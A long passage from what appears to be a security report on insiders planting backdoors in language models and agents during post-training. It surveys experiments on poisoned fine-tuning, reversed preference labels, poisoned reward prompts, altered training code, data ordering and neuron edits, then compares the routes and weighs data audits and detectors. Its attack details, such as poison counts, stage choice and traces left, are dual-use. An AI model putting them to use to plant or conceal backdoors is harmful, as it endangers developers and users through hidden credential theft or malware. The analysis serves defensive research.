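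*Sleeper Agents* showed that backdoors could survive safety training. According to the survey *Security Concerns for Large Language Models* (2025), adversarial training sometimes backfired by teaching the models to recognise their triggers more precisely, so that they looked safer in tests but still had the backdoor. The backdoors persisted most in the larger models and in those that reasoned in a hidden scratchpad before answering. Souly and colleagues note that supervised fine-tuning (SFT) was the most effective of the removal methods tried in *Sleeper Agents*, especially on smaller models. The experiments did not measure the smallest number of poisoned examples needed to plant a backdoor, and the models used are now several generations old.

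Souly and colleagues got a more encouraging result with their German-speaking versions of GPT-3.5-turbo. Further training on 100 German questions with English answers was enough to bring the backdoor's success rate below 30%. Similar training almost eliminated the backdoor from Pythia, an open model with 6.9 billion parameters. These examples targeted the payload directly, so the developer did not need to know the trigger but did need to know that the problem was unexpected German. A developer who did not suspect a particular behaviour would have no reason to write examples that correct it.

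Training on unrelated clean data can also weaken a backdoor, though it takes far more data. When Souly and colleagues put all the poisoned examples at the start of Llama's fine-tuning, the attack's success rate fell to nearly zero after 100,000 harmless examples. The same amount of clean data made little difference when they mixed the poisoned examples throughout. Presumably each poisoned example in a mixed dataset strengthens the backdoor again after the clean examples have weakened it.

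### A backdoored software agent

In *Understanding and Enhancing Backdoor Persistency in LLM Agent Post-Training* (October 2026), Zhan, Lyu and colleagues followed a backdoor through both SFT and reinforcement learning in AI agents that fix software bugs. When a trigger appeared in the code or the task description, the agent issued a command that would send stored credentials to an attacker. They assumed that the attacker supplies the base model to an unsuspecting developer, but an insider who tampers with a base checkpoint would be in a similar position.

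The developer in the experiment first applied 3,000 SFT updates, using records of agents that had completed their tasks properly. Before this training, the trigger worked in 100% of tests. Afterwards, it worked in 8% of tests on a 3-billion-parameter model, 20% on a 7-billion-parameter model and 7% on a 30-billion-parameter model. The developer then applied reinforcement learning that rewarded the agent for fixing bugs, after which the rates were 7%, 20% and 8%, respectively.

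SFT had therefore removed most of the behaviour, and reinforcement learning had removed almost none of what remained. One plausible reason is that reinforcement learning can discourage only what the model does during training. If the trigger never appears in the training tasks, the agent never sends out the credentials and never loses reward for it. SFT on clean data does not show the model the trigger either, but it may change the relevant weights more. Zhan and colleagues do not establish the mechanism, but they point to a similar finding in *Malice in Agentland* (2025), in which reinforcement learning made agents better at their ordinary tasks and left the success rate of their backdoors essentially unchanged.

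Some of the smaller differences may be noise. Each rate comes from 100 triggered tests, so a change from 7% to 8% is only one more success. In a second set of tests, with the trigger placed earlier in the agent's work, the rate rose from 6% to 12% for the largest model during reinforcement learning but stayed at 2% for the 7-billion-parameter model. These results do not yet establish that reinforcement learning strengthens backdoors.

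A rate of 8% may also sound safer than it is, because an agent can meet the same trigger many times. If each encounter is independent, an agent with an 8% chance of obeying will obey at least once in 32 encounters about 93% of the time. Zhan and colleagues also found that an attacker can make the backdoor survive later training much better by preparing the model with that training in mind.

Planting the backdoor reduced the number of test problems the largest model could fix from 101 to 20 out of 300. A customer who received only the backdoored model might not know that anything was missing. An insider's colleagues would usually have the earlier checkpoint and its scores, so they would be likely to investigate a drop of that size. In other experiments, backdoors caused little or no loss of ability, but this result still gives developers a good reason to compare checkpoints before and after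 every stage.

### A backdoor planted before post-training

In another study from October 2026, *Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning*, Hu, Hu and colleagues introduced the poison even earlier, during pretraining. They trained Qwen3 models from scratch on about 100 billion tokens (words or pieces of words) of web text, of which 0.1% was poison. They then post-trained the models to act as agents that operate a computer by typing commands, using SFT, direct preference optimisation (DPO) and reinforcement learning, all on clean data. The payload was a command to download and run an attacker's program.

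Hu and colleagues gave the agent 32 tries at each prompt and counted a success if it issued the command at least once. When the trigger was something that occurs naturally in some users' requests, the 4-billion-parameter model scored 92.0% after SFT, 91.3% after DPO and 92.7% after reinforcement learning. When the trigger was a rare string of characters, it scored only 10.5% after the final stage. Without a trigger, the models almost never issued the command. The poisoned models did about as well as clean ones on ordinary tasks, so capability tests would not have exposed the backdoor.

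These percentages are not directly comparable with those of Zhan and colleagues, who gave the agent one try per test. Let *p* be the chance of success on a single try. If it is the same for every prompt and the tries are independent, the chance of at least one success in 32 tries is

1 − (1 − *p*)³².

A score of 92.7% then requires a *p* of only about 8%. The true average could be higher, because some prompts may work much more often than others. But a backdoor that scored 92.7% in one study could be just as reliable as one with a rate of 8% in the other.

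The first stage of post-training, supervised fine-tuning (SFT), made the backdoor easier to use. The success rate was low straight after pre-training because the model had not yet learned the format in which users and agents exchange messages. Once SFT had taught it that format, the model began to output the planted command. A developer who tested only the base checkpoint could therefore have underestimated the threat from the backdoor.

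Hu and colleagues also found that success rose with model size. After all the training, the naturally occurring trigger had a success rate of 13.1% in the smallest model, with 600 million parameters, 51.9% in a model with 1.7 billion, and 92.7% in the largest, with 4 billion. They expect commercial-scale models to be at least as vulnerable, but that is a long extrapolation from models this small. In Zhan and colleagues' main tests, the middle-sized model kept the most of its backdoor, and the largest kept barely more than the smallest.

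The study also suggests that the finding of a near-constant count does not apply to every backdoor. In a single training run with 2,500 poisoned documents, the rare-string trigger scored 1.4%. The same setup scored 20.0% at the full 0.1%, which by the same proportion is about 500,000 documents. Yet Souly and colleagues had made a model produce gibberish with 250 documents. The required number probably depends on how complicated the payload is and how much training the backdoor must survive. The wording of the poison also mattered. With the same trigger and the same amount of text, one version reached the score of 92.7% and another reached 3.2%.

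### Which stage an insider would choose

An insider has a reason to make changes late in post-training, because those changes then face less further training. A backdoor planted in the first SFT dataset may have to survive more SFT, preference training, reinforcement learning and safety training, while one planted in the last dataset may face no further training. Zhan and colleagues' results suggest that the most important factor is whether another round of SFT follows. A backdoor planted after the last round might face only reinforcement learning, which did little to the backdoors in their experiment. However, SFT had already weakened those backdoors before reinforcement learning began, so the experiment did not test exactly that order.

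Placing poisoned examples late in a single stage is less clearly an advantage. Developers often lower the learning rate as a stage goes on, so the last examples change the model less. Souly and colleagues found that poison at the end of fine-tuning worked well if there were enough examples and the learning rate was constant, but much less well if the rate declined. An insider who controls the data but not its order or the learning rate can't be sure how well the poison will work.

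Datasets used late in training can also be easier to inspect. The Olmo 3 models were trained on 2.1 million demonstrations, including a safety dataset of 10,957. If each collection contained 50 poisoned examples, a reviewer who could recognise them and read 1,000 examples at random would have about a 2% chance of seeing at least one in the full collection and about a 99% chance in the safety dataset. A real reviewer might not recognise a poisoned example, especially one whose answer is a single harmless word. Careful reading would still achieve the most in small datasets near the end of training, where a missed backdoor would also be followed by the least further training.

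In Bowers and colleagues' experiments on safety classifiers, the poisoned fine-tuning was the last training the classifier received, so no later training could have weakened the backdoor. A company that trains its classifiers the same way would have to rely on controlling the training data and testing the finished classifier.

Given these findings, developers could finish training with a round of SFT on data that a separate team controls. This would probably weaken some backdoors, but it would not reliably remove them, since Zhan and colleagues' trigger still worked up to 20% of the time. It would also give anyone who could alter the final dataset a very good opportunity to insert a backdoor.

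### How far the results apply to frontier models

Most of these models are small and open. The fine-tuning and persistence experiments mostly used models with 1 billion to 30 billion parameters, and *ToxScreen* goes up to 70 billion. GPT-3.5-turbo is commercial but old. Bowers and colleagues' test on Claude Haiku 4.5 comes closest to a company's current system, but it concerned a classifier that only decides whether a request is harmful. None of these studies followed a backdoor through the complete post-training of a current flagship model.

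The experimenters also had more control than most insiders would. They chose the data, the learning rate, the number of passes over the data and when to stop, and they could start again if a run failed. A researcher who runs a whole post-training stage might have similar freedom. A contractor would have one attempt, and their examples would be mixed with other people's data in a pipeline that might discard some of them. These papers therefore show that a small number of poisoned examples can be enough, but not how many a particular insider would need.

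Every success rate here also comes from people who already knew the trigger, so it measures how well the backdoor works for its owner, not how likely an auditor would be to find it. A high rate does not prove that a trigger was planted unless it is compared with the rates for other phrases. In one safety classifier that *ToxScreen* examined, 97% of randomly chosen candidate phrases changed the classifier's answer, so the planted trigger did not stand out. Souly and colleagues used similar-looking phrases to guard against this mistake, and Hu and colleagues tested clean models with the trigger and poisoned models without it.

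Backdoors can also be activated by phrases the attacker did not choose as triggers. *ToxScreen* describes a Llama model whose trigger was the name of one US president. The names of two other presidents, which the researchers had not planted, activated the backdoor up to 97% of the time. An auditor might therefore find such a backdoor without guessing its exact trigger, though this might not work if the trigger is rarer or more specific.

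The payloads in these experiments were simple. The models switched language, produced gibberish, agreed to a request or repeated a fixed command. To instil a secret loyalty that requires judgement, an attacker would have to teach a model whom to favour and how to do so in situations its training data never covered. The models with a narrow secret loyalty in *Narrow Secret Loyalty Dodges Black-Box Audits* come closer to this, but the studies of poison counts did not measure how many examples a broader loyalty would need. The gap between the 250 documents used for gibberish and the much larger amount used for Hu and colleagues' more reliable backdoors suggests that the number could be far more than 50.

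## Experiments with corrupted feedback, training code and checkpoints

An insider who cannot edit the example answers may still be able to change preference labels, reinforcement learning tasks, training code or saved weights. Researchers have planted backdoors through each of these. Some attacks needed thousands of poisoned labels, while others needed no poisoned data and so would not show up in an audit of the training data.

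### Reversed preference labels

Suppose the garden centre hires contractors to pick the better of two answers from the model. One contractor writes a question that mentions a lighthouse and picks whichever answer says more about turnips. This contractor has less control than the employee who wrote demonstrations, because the model writes both answers.

The label first affects the reward model, which gives each answer a score. For each pair, training adjusts the reward model to reduce

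log(1 + e^(*r*₋ − *r*₊)),

where *r*₊ is the score of the answer marked as better and *r*₋ is the score of the other. The quantity is small when *r*₊ is well above *r*₋. Reversing the label swaps the two scores, so the same procedure now raises the score of the worse answer. If the contractor reverses labels only where a lighthouse appears, the reward model can learn a separate rule for lighthouses and score everything else as before.

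The chat model then trains against those scores, so the backdoor has to survive two rounds of training. In *Universal Jailbreak Backdoors from Poisoned Human Feedback*, Rando and Tramèr (2023) measured how much of it survives each round. They used Llama 2 models with 7 billion and 13 billion parameters and an open Anthropic dataset of about 42,500 comparisons of harmful and harmless answers. To imitate a malicious annotator, they added a trigger to some of the harmful requests and marked the more harmful answer as better.

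The reward model was easy to corrupt. Reversing 0.5% of the labels, or 212 pairs, lowered the smaller reward model's accuracy on triggered prompts from 73% to about 43%, so it scored the harmful answer higher more often than not. With 10% reversed, accuracy fell to 27%, the same as if all the original model's judgements had been reversed. Accuracy on prompts without the trigger never dropped, so a routine test of the reward model would have looked normal.

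The chat model was much harder to corrupt, as the results for the 7-billion-parameter models show:

| Labels reversed | Reward model accuracy, no trigger | Reward model accuracy, with trigger | Backdoor in the chat model |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 73.1% | 73.3% | No |
| 1% | 74.6% | 42.3% | No |
| 3% | 74.1% | 38.2% | Only with a second pass of reinforcement learning, or on a single topic |
| 4% | 74.0% | 30.4% | No |
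| 5% | 74.4% | 28.2% | Yes |
| 10% | 74.1% | 27.2% | Yes |

At 4%, the reward model favoured the harmful answer about 70% of the time when the trigger was present, yet the chat model trained against it still behaved safely. One likely reason is that the reward model can reward a harmful answer only if the chat model writes one, and a model that has learned to refuse seldom does. This kind of reinforcement learning also subtracts a penalty from the reward as the model moves away from its starting point. Rando and Tramèr also suggest that a method that copes with the frequent honest disagreements among human annotators may cope with some dishonest labels too.

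The 5% threshold is about 2,100 pairs in this dataset. Rando and Tramèr thought corrupting that many was probably impractical for a real attacker, but whether it is depends on the attacker's job. If 20 contractors share the work equally, one of them could reach 5% only by corrupting everything they submit. A data engineer who can edit the finished dataset doesn't have that limit.

Their attack also relied on three features of the pipeline. The same annotator wrote the prompt and labelled the answers, nobody checked the labels, and reinforcement learning reused the prompts from the comparisons. If a developer drew the reinforcement learning prompts from somewhere else, the trigger would probably never appear at that stage, so the chat model couldn't learn from it. A content filter would help less, because this kind of dataset is supposed to contain harmful requests.

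### Preference data without a reward model

Direct preference optimisation (DPO) does not use a reward model, which removes one of the two barriers. In *Universal Jailbreak Backdoors in Large Language Model Alignment*, Baumann (2024) applied the same attack to DPO and three related methods and questioned their robustness. In *GREAT*, Dutta, Xu and colleagues (2025) then tested DPO with a different kind of trigger.

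Dutta and colleagues used anger as a backdoor trigger instead of a secret word, so that users could activate the backdoor without knowing it existed. They wanted the model to give harmful answers whenever somebody made a violent request and sounded angry. They generated more than 5,000 angry sentences, attached a selection of them to violent requests in the Anthropic dataset, and reversed the preferences.

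The researchers poisoned either 1% or 10% of the data and tested the models on angry sentences that had not appeared in training. Llama 3.1 8B gave harmful answers to 72% of the violent requests that came with these sentences at 1% poisoning, and to 86% at 10%. These figures overstate how specific the backdoor was, because the same models also gave harmful answers to 24% and 28% of normal inputs. When the researchers used a single rare word as the trigger and poisoned 1% of the data, angry sentences still drew harmful answers 48% of the time, although the model had never trained on them.

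Dutta and colleagues also repeated the attack with a reward model and reinforcement learning, and it was only slightly weaker. With 1% of the data poisoned, Gemma 2B gave harmful answers to 57% of violent requests with unfamiliar angry sentences, compared with 62% under DPO. Their rare-word trigger worked 63% of the time in this setting, also with 1% of the data poisoned, a level at which Rando and Tramèr had found no backdoor.

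It is not clear why the two studies disagree. One possible reason is that Dutta and colleagues poisoned only violent requests. Rando and Tramèr had also found that a backdoor limited to one topic needs a smaller share of poisoned data, but they still needed 3%. The studies also used different models and measured harm differently. In both, the poisoned answers were also used in an earlier round of SFT. One percent of this dataset would be about 425 examples, far more than the 50 to 100 that planted backdoors in other SFT experiments. This could explain some of Dutta and colleagues' success, although SFT alone did not produce a backdoor that worked on new topics in Rando and Tramèr's experiments. Given this disagreement, developers should not treat 5% as a safe margin.

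Six existing defences weakened the angry-tone backdoor by varying amounts, but none removed it. A language model acting as an auditor did better when the researchers told it what kind of trigger to look for. The trigger's breadth may help defenders more than the existing defences or the auditor, because safety testers write many hostile requests and could activate the backdoor by accident.

### Reinforcement learning with an honest grader

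When the grader is a program that checks answers to mathematics or programming problems, a reviewer can read it and confirm that it works. In April 2026, Guo, Shi and colleagues (2026), in *Backdoors in RLVR*, showed that an attacker can plant a backdoor without changing it. (RLVR stands for reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards.)

The researchers assumed an attacker who could add prompts to the training set but could not change the grader or write any of the model's answers. Each poisoned prompt combined an ordinary problem with a harmful request, and was designed so that refusing the request also lost the model the reward for the problem. The grader checked only whether the solution was correct, and it did this accurately. But the model earned more reward when it complied with the harmful request, so training taught it to comply.

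Researchers added 200 poisoned prompts to sets of about 8,000 mathematics problems, 13,000 science questions and 10,000 programming tasks, an average of about 2%. They trained five open models with 3 billion to 14 billion parameters on these sets. The models complied with 61% to 76% of harmful requests when the trigger was present, while models trained on the same tasks without the poison complied with 11% to 26%. As in the SFT experiments, the number of poisoned prompts mattered much more than their share of the dataset.

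In every combination of model and task, the poisoned model scored within 1.4 percentage points of the clean one on general benchmarks, and sometimes scored higher. Without the trigger, their safety scores differed by at most 0.6 points. General benchmarks and standard safety tests would therefore have given a developer little reason to look further.

Reinforcement learning can strengthen only behaviour that the model already produces, and it teaches the model nothing when every answer in a group earns the same reward. But the models in this study already complied with some harmful requests. The unmodified 7-billion-parameter Qwen model did so 13.9% of the time with the trigger present. Guo and colleagues sampled eight answers to each prompt. If every answer had that chance, independently of the others, at least one would comply in

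1 − (1 − 0.139)⁸ ≈ 70%

of groups. The answer also had to solve the problem to earn the reward, so the real figure would be lower, but training would still have had many examples of compliance to reinforce.

The same reasoning suggests that reinforcement learning cannot strengthen a preference the model has never shown. If a model has never favoured a particular seed merchant, an insider would probably need to introduce that loyalty some other way first. *Lazare, veni foras* (Zeng, Severi and colleagues, 2026) reports that two other studies from 2026, *Sleeper Cell* and *Kerkoporta*, combined SFT with reinforcement learning to make software agents issue malicious commands after a trigger.

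Guo and colleagues compared their reinforcement learning attack with poisoned SFT on a 3-billion-parameter model. About 50 poisoned SFT examples had a similar effect to 200 reinforcement learning prompts. But 200 SFT examples lowered the model's average benchmark score from 45.6 to 42.7, while reinforcement learning left it at 45.5. The reinforcement learning backdoor also generalized better to kinds of harmful task that were not in the poisoned data, succeeding 82% of the time against 39% for SFT. An insider might therefore accept the extra work to get a backdoor that is more general and harder to notice.

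The method's main weakness is that its trigger is a long set of instructions, which is easier to spot than a single word. The poisoned prompts also contain harmful requests, which do not normally appear among mathematics problems. A developer who screens reinforcement learning prompts as carefully as chat data would have a good chance of finding them, unlike one who checks only the grader.

An insider who can edit the grader would not need this arrangement. They could add a rule that gives extra reward for the payload when the trigger appears, but the rule would have no effect unless the model already produced the payload occasionally. Unlike poisoned prompts, the rule would leave a visible change in the grader's code.

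### Training code and the order of the data

At each training step, code calculates the loss, a number that measures how far the model's output is from what the developer wants, and adjusts the weights to reduce it. Anyone who can edit that calculation can change what the model learns without editing the training examples.

In *Blind Backdoors in Deep Learning Models*, Bagdasaryan and Shmatikov (2020) showed that altered training code can plant backdoors in image classifiers and other models. Their code created poisoned inputs in memory during training and balanced two goals, so that the model learned the hidden task and still did well at its proper one. They called the attack "blind" because the attacker never changed the stored data, watched the code run or saw the finished model. An employee who maintains a shared training library is in roughly this position. They might not know which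 models will use their code, and they would not need access to any of them.

After such a run, every example in the dataset is still clean, so an investigator would need to know exactly which code ran, including its libraries. Checking the main code repository may not be enough, as the SolarWinds attack showed. Creating and learning from extra inputs also takes extra computation, so an unexplained slowdown could be a clue, as it was with XZ Utils.

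The order in which a model sees its data can matter too. In a simple form of training, each update is

*w*ₜ₊₁ = *w*ₜ − *η* *g*(*w*ₜ, *B*ₜ),

where *w*ₜ is the current set of weights, *B*ₜ is the next batch of examples, *η* is the learning rate and *g* is the gradient, the direction in which the loss rises fastest. Each gradient depends on the weights left by the previous batch, so the same examples in a different order produce a different model. Developers normally shuffle the data at random and assume that the order does not favour any particular behaviour.

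*Manipulating SGD with Data Ordering Attacks* (2021) describes how an attacker could exploit that assumption. (SGD, or stochastic gradient descent, trains a model in small batches.) The attacker looks for genuine examples whose combined gradient is close to the one poisoned examples would have produced. Training on those genuine examples together moves the weights in nearly the same direction as the poisoned examples would. The researchers used this method to plant backdoors without adding or altering any data.

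Both results predate current language models, and the second may be hard to scale up. Its theoretical argument assumes that the covariance matrix of the gradients is non-singular, which roughly means that the genuine examples can together push the weights in any direction. This assumption cannot hold for a model with 8 billion weights if the matrix is calculated from a dataset of 2.1 million demonstrations, because the dataset has at most 2.1 million independent gradients and the weights can move in 8 billion independent directions. An attacker might still get close enough for a simple backdoor, because the update does not have to match exactly.

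Fine-tuning experiments by Souly and colleagues suggest that the order of training data affects backdoors in language models. The experiments changed the position of poisoned examples, so they do not show that reordering clean data would be enough to create a backdoor.

A developer can guard against this with fairly little effort by recording the random seed, the number the shuffling code uses to generate the order. Anyone can then recreate the order and compare it with the one used in the run. The seed should come from a source that the person running the job doesn't control, or they could try many seeds and keep the one they like.

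### Editing a few neurons

The most direct method is to change the saved weights without any training. Researchers had edited image classifiers this way for several years, and in 2023 the company Mithril Security edited an open language model to state a chosen falsehood while performing normally on standard benchmarks. *Lazare, veni foras*, published by Microsoft researchers in November 2026, applied the idea to AI agents that can run commands, using a method called Lazarus.

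The attack by Zeng and colleagues relies on dormant neurons. A neuron in this kind of model is a small unit that responds to certain patterns in the text and makes some next words more or less likely. One layer can contain more than 12,000 neurons, and some are dormant, meaning that removing them makes almost no difference to the model's predictions. Zeng and colleagues rewrote a few dormant neurons in the last such layer so that they stayed nearly inactive until a trigger appeared. Each then pushed the model to output one piece, or token, of a command, so a seven-token payload needs about seven neurons.

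This limits the length of the payload but does little to limit the damage. A short command can download and run a program of any length, with whatever permissions the agent has. An agent that can read company passwords could therefore send them to the attacker.

The researchers changed seven neurons in Nemotron-Terminal-8B, an NVIDIA model for command-line work, using records of only 23 agent tasks, seven of which contained the trigger. The edited model predicted the payload in 98.8% of triggered tests. Using 2,405 records raised this to 99.7%. On Qwen3.6-27B, changing six neurons led to a rate of 51.0% with 23 records and 83.7% with 2,393. The method also worked on a 31-billion-parameter Gemma model.

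Zeng and colleagues could calculate the new weights directly instead of retraining the model. They then usually refined these weights with a few hundred training steps that changed only the edited neurons. Each neuron has three lists of weights. If each list has 4,096 entries, a typical length for a model of this size, seven neurons contain about 86,000 weights, or roughly 0.001% of the model's 8 billion.

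The edited models never produced the payload without the trigger in these tests, which included one set of 2,169 cases without the trigger for the Nemotron model. With no failures in 2,169 independent tests, the true rate could still be as high as about 0.14%, but a developer would be unlikely to find the backdoor by chance. Benchmarks would not have helped much either. The original Qwen model completed 41 of 88 command-line tasks and each of the two edited versions completed 37, a drop small enough to be noise.

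The success rates need some caution because Zeng and colleagues mostly measured whether the model predicted the payload at the right point in a recorded task, rather than letting it act freely from start to finish. The payload must also match the format that the agent's software accepts as a command. When they trained one edit to work with several formats, it succeeded in 26% and 75% of tests on two agents whose formats were included in the training, and in 40% on a third whose format was not. An insider would usually know which format the company uses, so matching it would be easier for them than for somebody tampering with a public model.

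Zeng and colleagues name insiders with write access to weights as a threat to companies that develop their own models. Help Net Security's *Microsoft researchers demonstrate hidden backdoor technique for AI agents* reports that Microsoft has not observed anyone using the technique in a real attack. The technique may be starting to require less skill, though. The researchers say that Claude Code, an AI coding agent running Claude Opus 4.5, found the central idea by itself in February 2026.

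### Finding the edited neurons

Two of the detection methods in the Microsoft study work without a copy of the original weights. The researchers collected 114 edited checkpoints and 103 clean ones. In the first method, AI agents inspected the checkpoints one at a time. GPT-6 Astra identified 73% of the edited checkpoints and wrongly flagged only one clean checkpoint, but it declined to give a verdict on nearly all the others. Claude Opus 5.5 identified 56% of the edited checkpoints and wrongly declared another 41% of them clean.

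The researchers then built a simpler detector that looks for neurons with unusual weights. On checkpoints held back for testing, it caught 32 of 35 edited ones, or 91.4%, and wrongly flagged 3 of 31 clean ones, or 9.7%. That false alarm rate would be a problem if tampering were rare. Suppose that one checkpoint in 1,000 has a backdoor. The chance that a flagged checkpoint really has one is then

(0.001 × 0.914) / (0.001 × 0.914 + 0.999 × 0.097) ≈ 0.9%.

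Investigators would have to examine more than 100 flagged checkpoints for each real backdoor. A frontier company has relatively few release candidates and could investigate every alarm, but a public site that hosts many thousands of models would struggle to do so.

The detector's task was also made easier because all the edited checkpoints came from the method it was designed to catch. In ITPro's *Microsoft says small tweaks to model weights could create AI ‘sleeper agents’*, Kevin Kirkwood, chief information security officer at the security company Exabeam, said that catching experimental edits does not show that a scanner would catch an edit that an attacker had designed to avoid it. He also complained that Microsoft's announcement gave no detection rates or costs. The paper reports some detection rates but does not address his first objection.

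Dimitris Papailiopoulos, one of the researchers, told Help Net Security that reliable detection requires comparing a model with its original, unmodified weights. This is easy when the two files should be identical. If an insider edits seven neurons after the company has approved a checkpoint, subtracting the approved weights from the released ones gives zero everywhere except in those neurons. Comparing cryptographic hashes, short codes calculated from each entire file, would show that something had changed but not where. With a signed record of the approved hash, the servers could reject any other file.

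Comparing checkpoints from two stages of training is harder, because legitimate training also changes the weights. Microsoft advises looking at the pattern of changes. Fine-tuning usually makes small changes across the whole model, whereas Microsoft's implanted neurons involve large changes in a few places. This should work well against an edit like Lazarus, though an insider might spread a different edit more widely. The comparison would also miss a backdoor added before the company saved its reference copy, because both files would contain it.

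### Replacing the whole checkpoint

An insider with write access could also replace the approved file with a different model, perhaps a copy fine-tuned on poisoned examples and swapped in shortly before release. Tian's former colleagues at ByteDance accuse him of a crude version of this.

The neurons changed in a Lazarus edit output a fixed command, while a fine-tuned substitute could learn any behaviour that training can teach, possibly including a loyalty that shows itself in different ways. But the insider has to train the substitute. That may take little compute for a small safety classifier, but fine-tuning a flagship model takes many processors, and somebody would normally have to account for their use. The substitute also has to perform like the approved model, since colleagues who know that model's benchmark scores and style may notice a difference.

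A Lazarus edit stands out to an investigator comparing weights because it makes a few large changes. The pattern of changes would not reveal a fine-tuned substitute, which has small changes throughout, as a legitimate update does. A hash would reveal either attack if the company recorded it before the attack and checks it against the file that its servers load. Without this check, a company might notice a swap only through the model's behaviour or the access logs.

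### What each route requires

The table compares the routes. The entries for reward models, automatic graders and Lazarus draw on the experiments above. The entries on traces are mostly inferences from how each method works. "None" under compute means that the route needs no compute beyond the company's planned training run.

| Route | Data access | Code access | Weight access | Extra compute | Likely trace |
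|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reversed preference labels | Write; from about 1% to 5% of pairs in experiments | None | None | None | Reversed pairs in the stored data, linked to a labeller or editor |
| Poisoned reinforcement learning prompts | Write; about 200 prompts | None | None | Some, to select effective prompts | Unusual prompts in the task set; grader unchanged |
| Altered grader | None | Write, to the grader | None | None | A code change; odd rewards in the training logs |
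| Altered loss calculation | None | Write, to the training code or a library | None | Some, during the run | A code change, if records cover the code that ran; perhaps a slower run |
| Chosen data order | Read | Write, to the code that orders the data | Read, to calculate gradients | Some, to search for an order | An order that the recorded seed does not reproduce |
| Edited neurons | A few example tasks | None | Read and write | Very little | A changed hash; large differences in a few neurons |
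| Swapped checkpoint | Enough to train the substitute | None | Write; read if the substitute is a fine-tuned copy | A fine-tuning run, unless a substitute already exists | A changed hash; small differences throughout; a record of the file being replaced |

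## Tests of audits that inspect the training data

Poisoned examples, reversed labels and unusual reinforcement learning prompts stay in the stored training data. A data audit inspects that data for poisoned or unexplained examples. Auditors can read a sample, have a language model score every example, trace a suspicious behaviour back to the examples that taught it, or check who added each example and why. Most of these methods work only if poisoned examples differ recognisably from clean ones, but checking who added an example does not require this.

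Data audits do not cover attacks on the training code or the weights. The survey *Security in the Fine-Tuning Lifecycle of Large Language Models* (Li, Liu and colleagues, 2026) describes experiments in which defences built for one phase of fine-tuning rarely worked against attacks from another phase.

### Reading a random sample

Suppose a developer has 500,000 SFT demonstrations, and an insider wrote 250 of them to plant a backdoor. An auditor reads *n* examples chosen at random. The chance that at least one of them is poisoned is about

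1 − (1 − 250/500,000)ⁿ.

The chance is about 39% for a sample of 1,000 examples and 92% for a sample of 5,000. One person reading 70 examples an hour would need about 71 hours to read the larger sample. If the insider had written only 50 examples, a number that was often sufficient in the SFT experiments, the chance for the larger sample would fall to 39%.

The reader must also recognise a poisoned example. A reader who recognises only one in five has a 39% chance of finding at least one in a sample of 5,000, the same chance a perfect reader would have with a sample of 1,000.

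Readers find some kinds of poisoned examples more easily than others. A harmful request in a set of mathematics problems, as in Guo and colleagues' reinforcement learning attack, is easy to spot. An answer that recommends one seed merchant's bulbs looks like ordinary gardening advice, and would seem odd only to someone who had read dozens of similar answers. Readers would probably do better if they first grouped the sample by topic or repeated wording, so that examples with the same purpose appeared together.

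### Scoring every example with a language model

An auditor can have a language model read the whole dataset. The auditor tells the model what to look for, the model gives each example a suspicion score, and the auditor flags every example that scores above a chosen threshold. *Probe-Based Data Attribution* (Xiao and Aranguri, 2026) puts the cost of rating 378,341 preference pairs this way at $500, or a little over a tenth of a cent per pair.

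But because poison is rare, even a very accurate filter will flag mostly clean examples, as with the detector for edited checkpoints. Suppose a filter catches 99% of poisoned examples and wrongly flags 1% of clean ones. In the dataset of 500,000, it would miss two or three of the 250 poisoned examples and flag the other 247 or so, along with about 5,000 clean ones. Under 5% of the flagged examples would be poisoned.

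That would still be a very useful filter. Deleting everything it flagged would remove about 1% of the data and leave far too few poisoned examples to plant the backdoors tested in the SFT experiments. To find out who was responsible, the developer would have to read the flagged examples, which would take about 75 hours. But those examples would include nearly all the poisoned ones, whereas a random sample of the same size would include two or three.

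A good filter also forces an attacker to submit more poison. If it catches a share *c* of poisoned examples and the attacker needs *b* of them to get through, the attacker has to submit about

*b* / (1 − *c*).

If *b* = 50 poisoned examples must survive filtering for the backdoor to work, an attacker has to insert 100 when the filter catches half of them and 5,000 when it catches 99%. A contractor would struggle to slip 5,000 into a dataset of 500,000.

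Banerjee and Aarne use similar arithmetic to reach a more pessimistic conclusion about pre-training. They estimate that if a filter removed 99% of poisoned tokens, an attacker would need to insert 29 million of them, which is only 0.000029% of a very large corpus. Post-training datasets are much smaller, so the same filter would protect them better.

### Detection rates in tests

Text filters have so far fallen far short of 99% on poison that does not look harmful. Egler, Schulman and Carlini (2025) ran the most informative test in *Detecting Adversarial Fine-tuning with Auditing Agents*. They built an AI agent to judge whether a fine-tuning job was an attack, assuming the attacker was a customer who uploads a malicious dataset to a company's fine-tuning service. An auditor would face much the same problem with an insider's dataset.

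The researchers used eight known attacks, all of which passed ordinary content moderation, and five harmless datasets. The agent, which ran on Claude Sonnet 4, audited each job 20 times and gave it a risk score from 0 to 10. When it could only read the training data, it detected 23.1% of attacks at a false-alarm rate of 1%, and 43.1% at 5%. When it could also summarise the whole dataset, run code, and question and test the models, it detected 56.2% of attacks at a false-alarm rate of 1%.

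These figures are for whole datasets, so a developer can't use them in the calculation above, which concerned single examples. They are also imprecise, because the agent made just 100 audits of harmless jobs, covering only five datasets. A false-alarm rate of 1% therefore represents a single mistake. Some of the false alarms pointed to real problems, because fine-tuning on harmless data can accidentally weaken a model's refusals.

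In one attack, only 1% of the examples were harmful. The agent looked at examples one at a time and usually stopped after about 20 steps. Even if it had spent every step reading a random example, it would have had only an 18% chance of seeing a harmful one. The agent could detect the attack once Egler and colleagues gave it a tool that had other copies of a language model summarise every part of the dataset and then combined the summaries. An AI auditor that reads only a few examples can miss rare poison just as a person can, but having an AI read the whole dataset costs much less than having a person do it.

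Repeating the audit helped too. When ten agents each read data and questioned the models, and another agent reviewed their findings, the audit detected 49.4% of attacks with no false alarms, compared with 5.6% for a single agent with the same tools. Claude Sonnet 4 did better than o3 and Qwen 2.5. All three models are now old, so a current one might do better than these figures suggest.

Simpler filters look for statistical oddities. One common measure is perplexity, which is high when a text is hard for a language model to predict. Filtering by perplexity relies on poisoned text being less predictable than clean text. *Adversarial Benchmarks and BenchDoor Attacks* (2026) tested this assumption on poisoned training data for three tasks, allowing a false-alarm rate of up to 5%. The filter found 2.8% of the poisoned data in one task and none in the other two. The poisoned inputs were more predictable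 than the clean ones.

A second filter in the same study flagged examples that the model still predicted badly after training on them. On two of the tasks, the model predicted every poisoned example better than every clean one. Flagging the best-predicted examples would therefore have worked very well on those tasks, but a developer would have to know in advance whether to flag the best-predicted or the worst-predicted examples.

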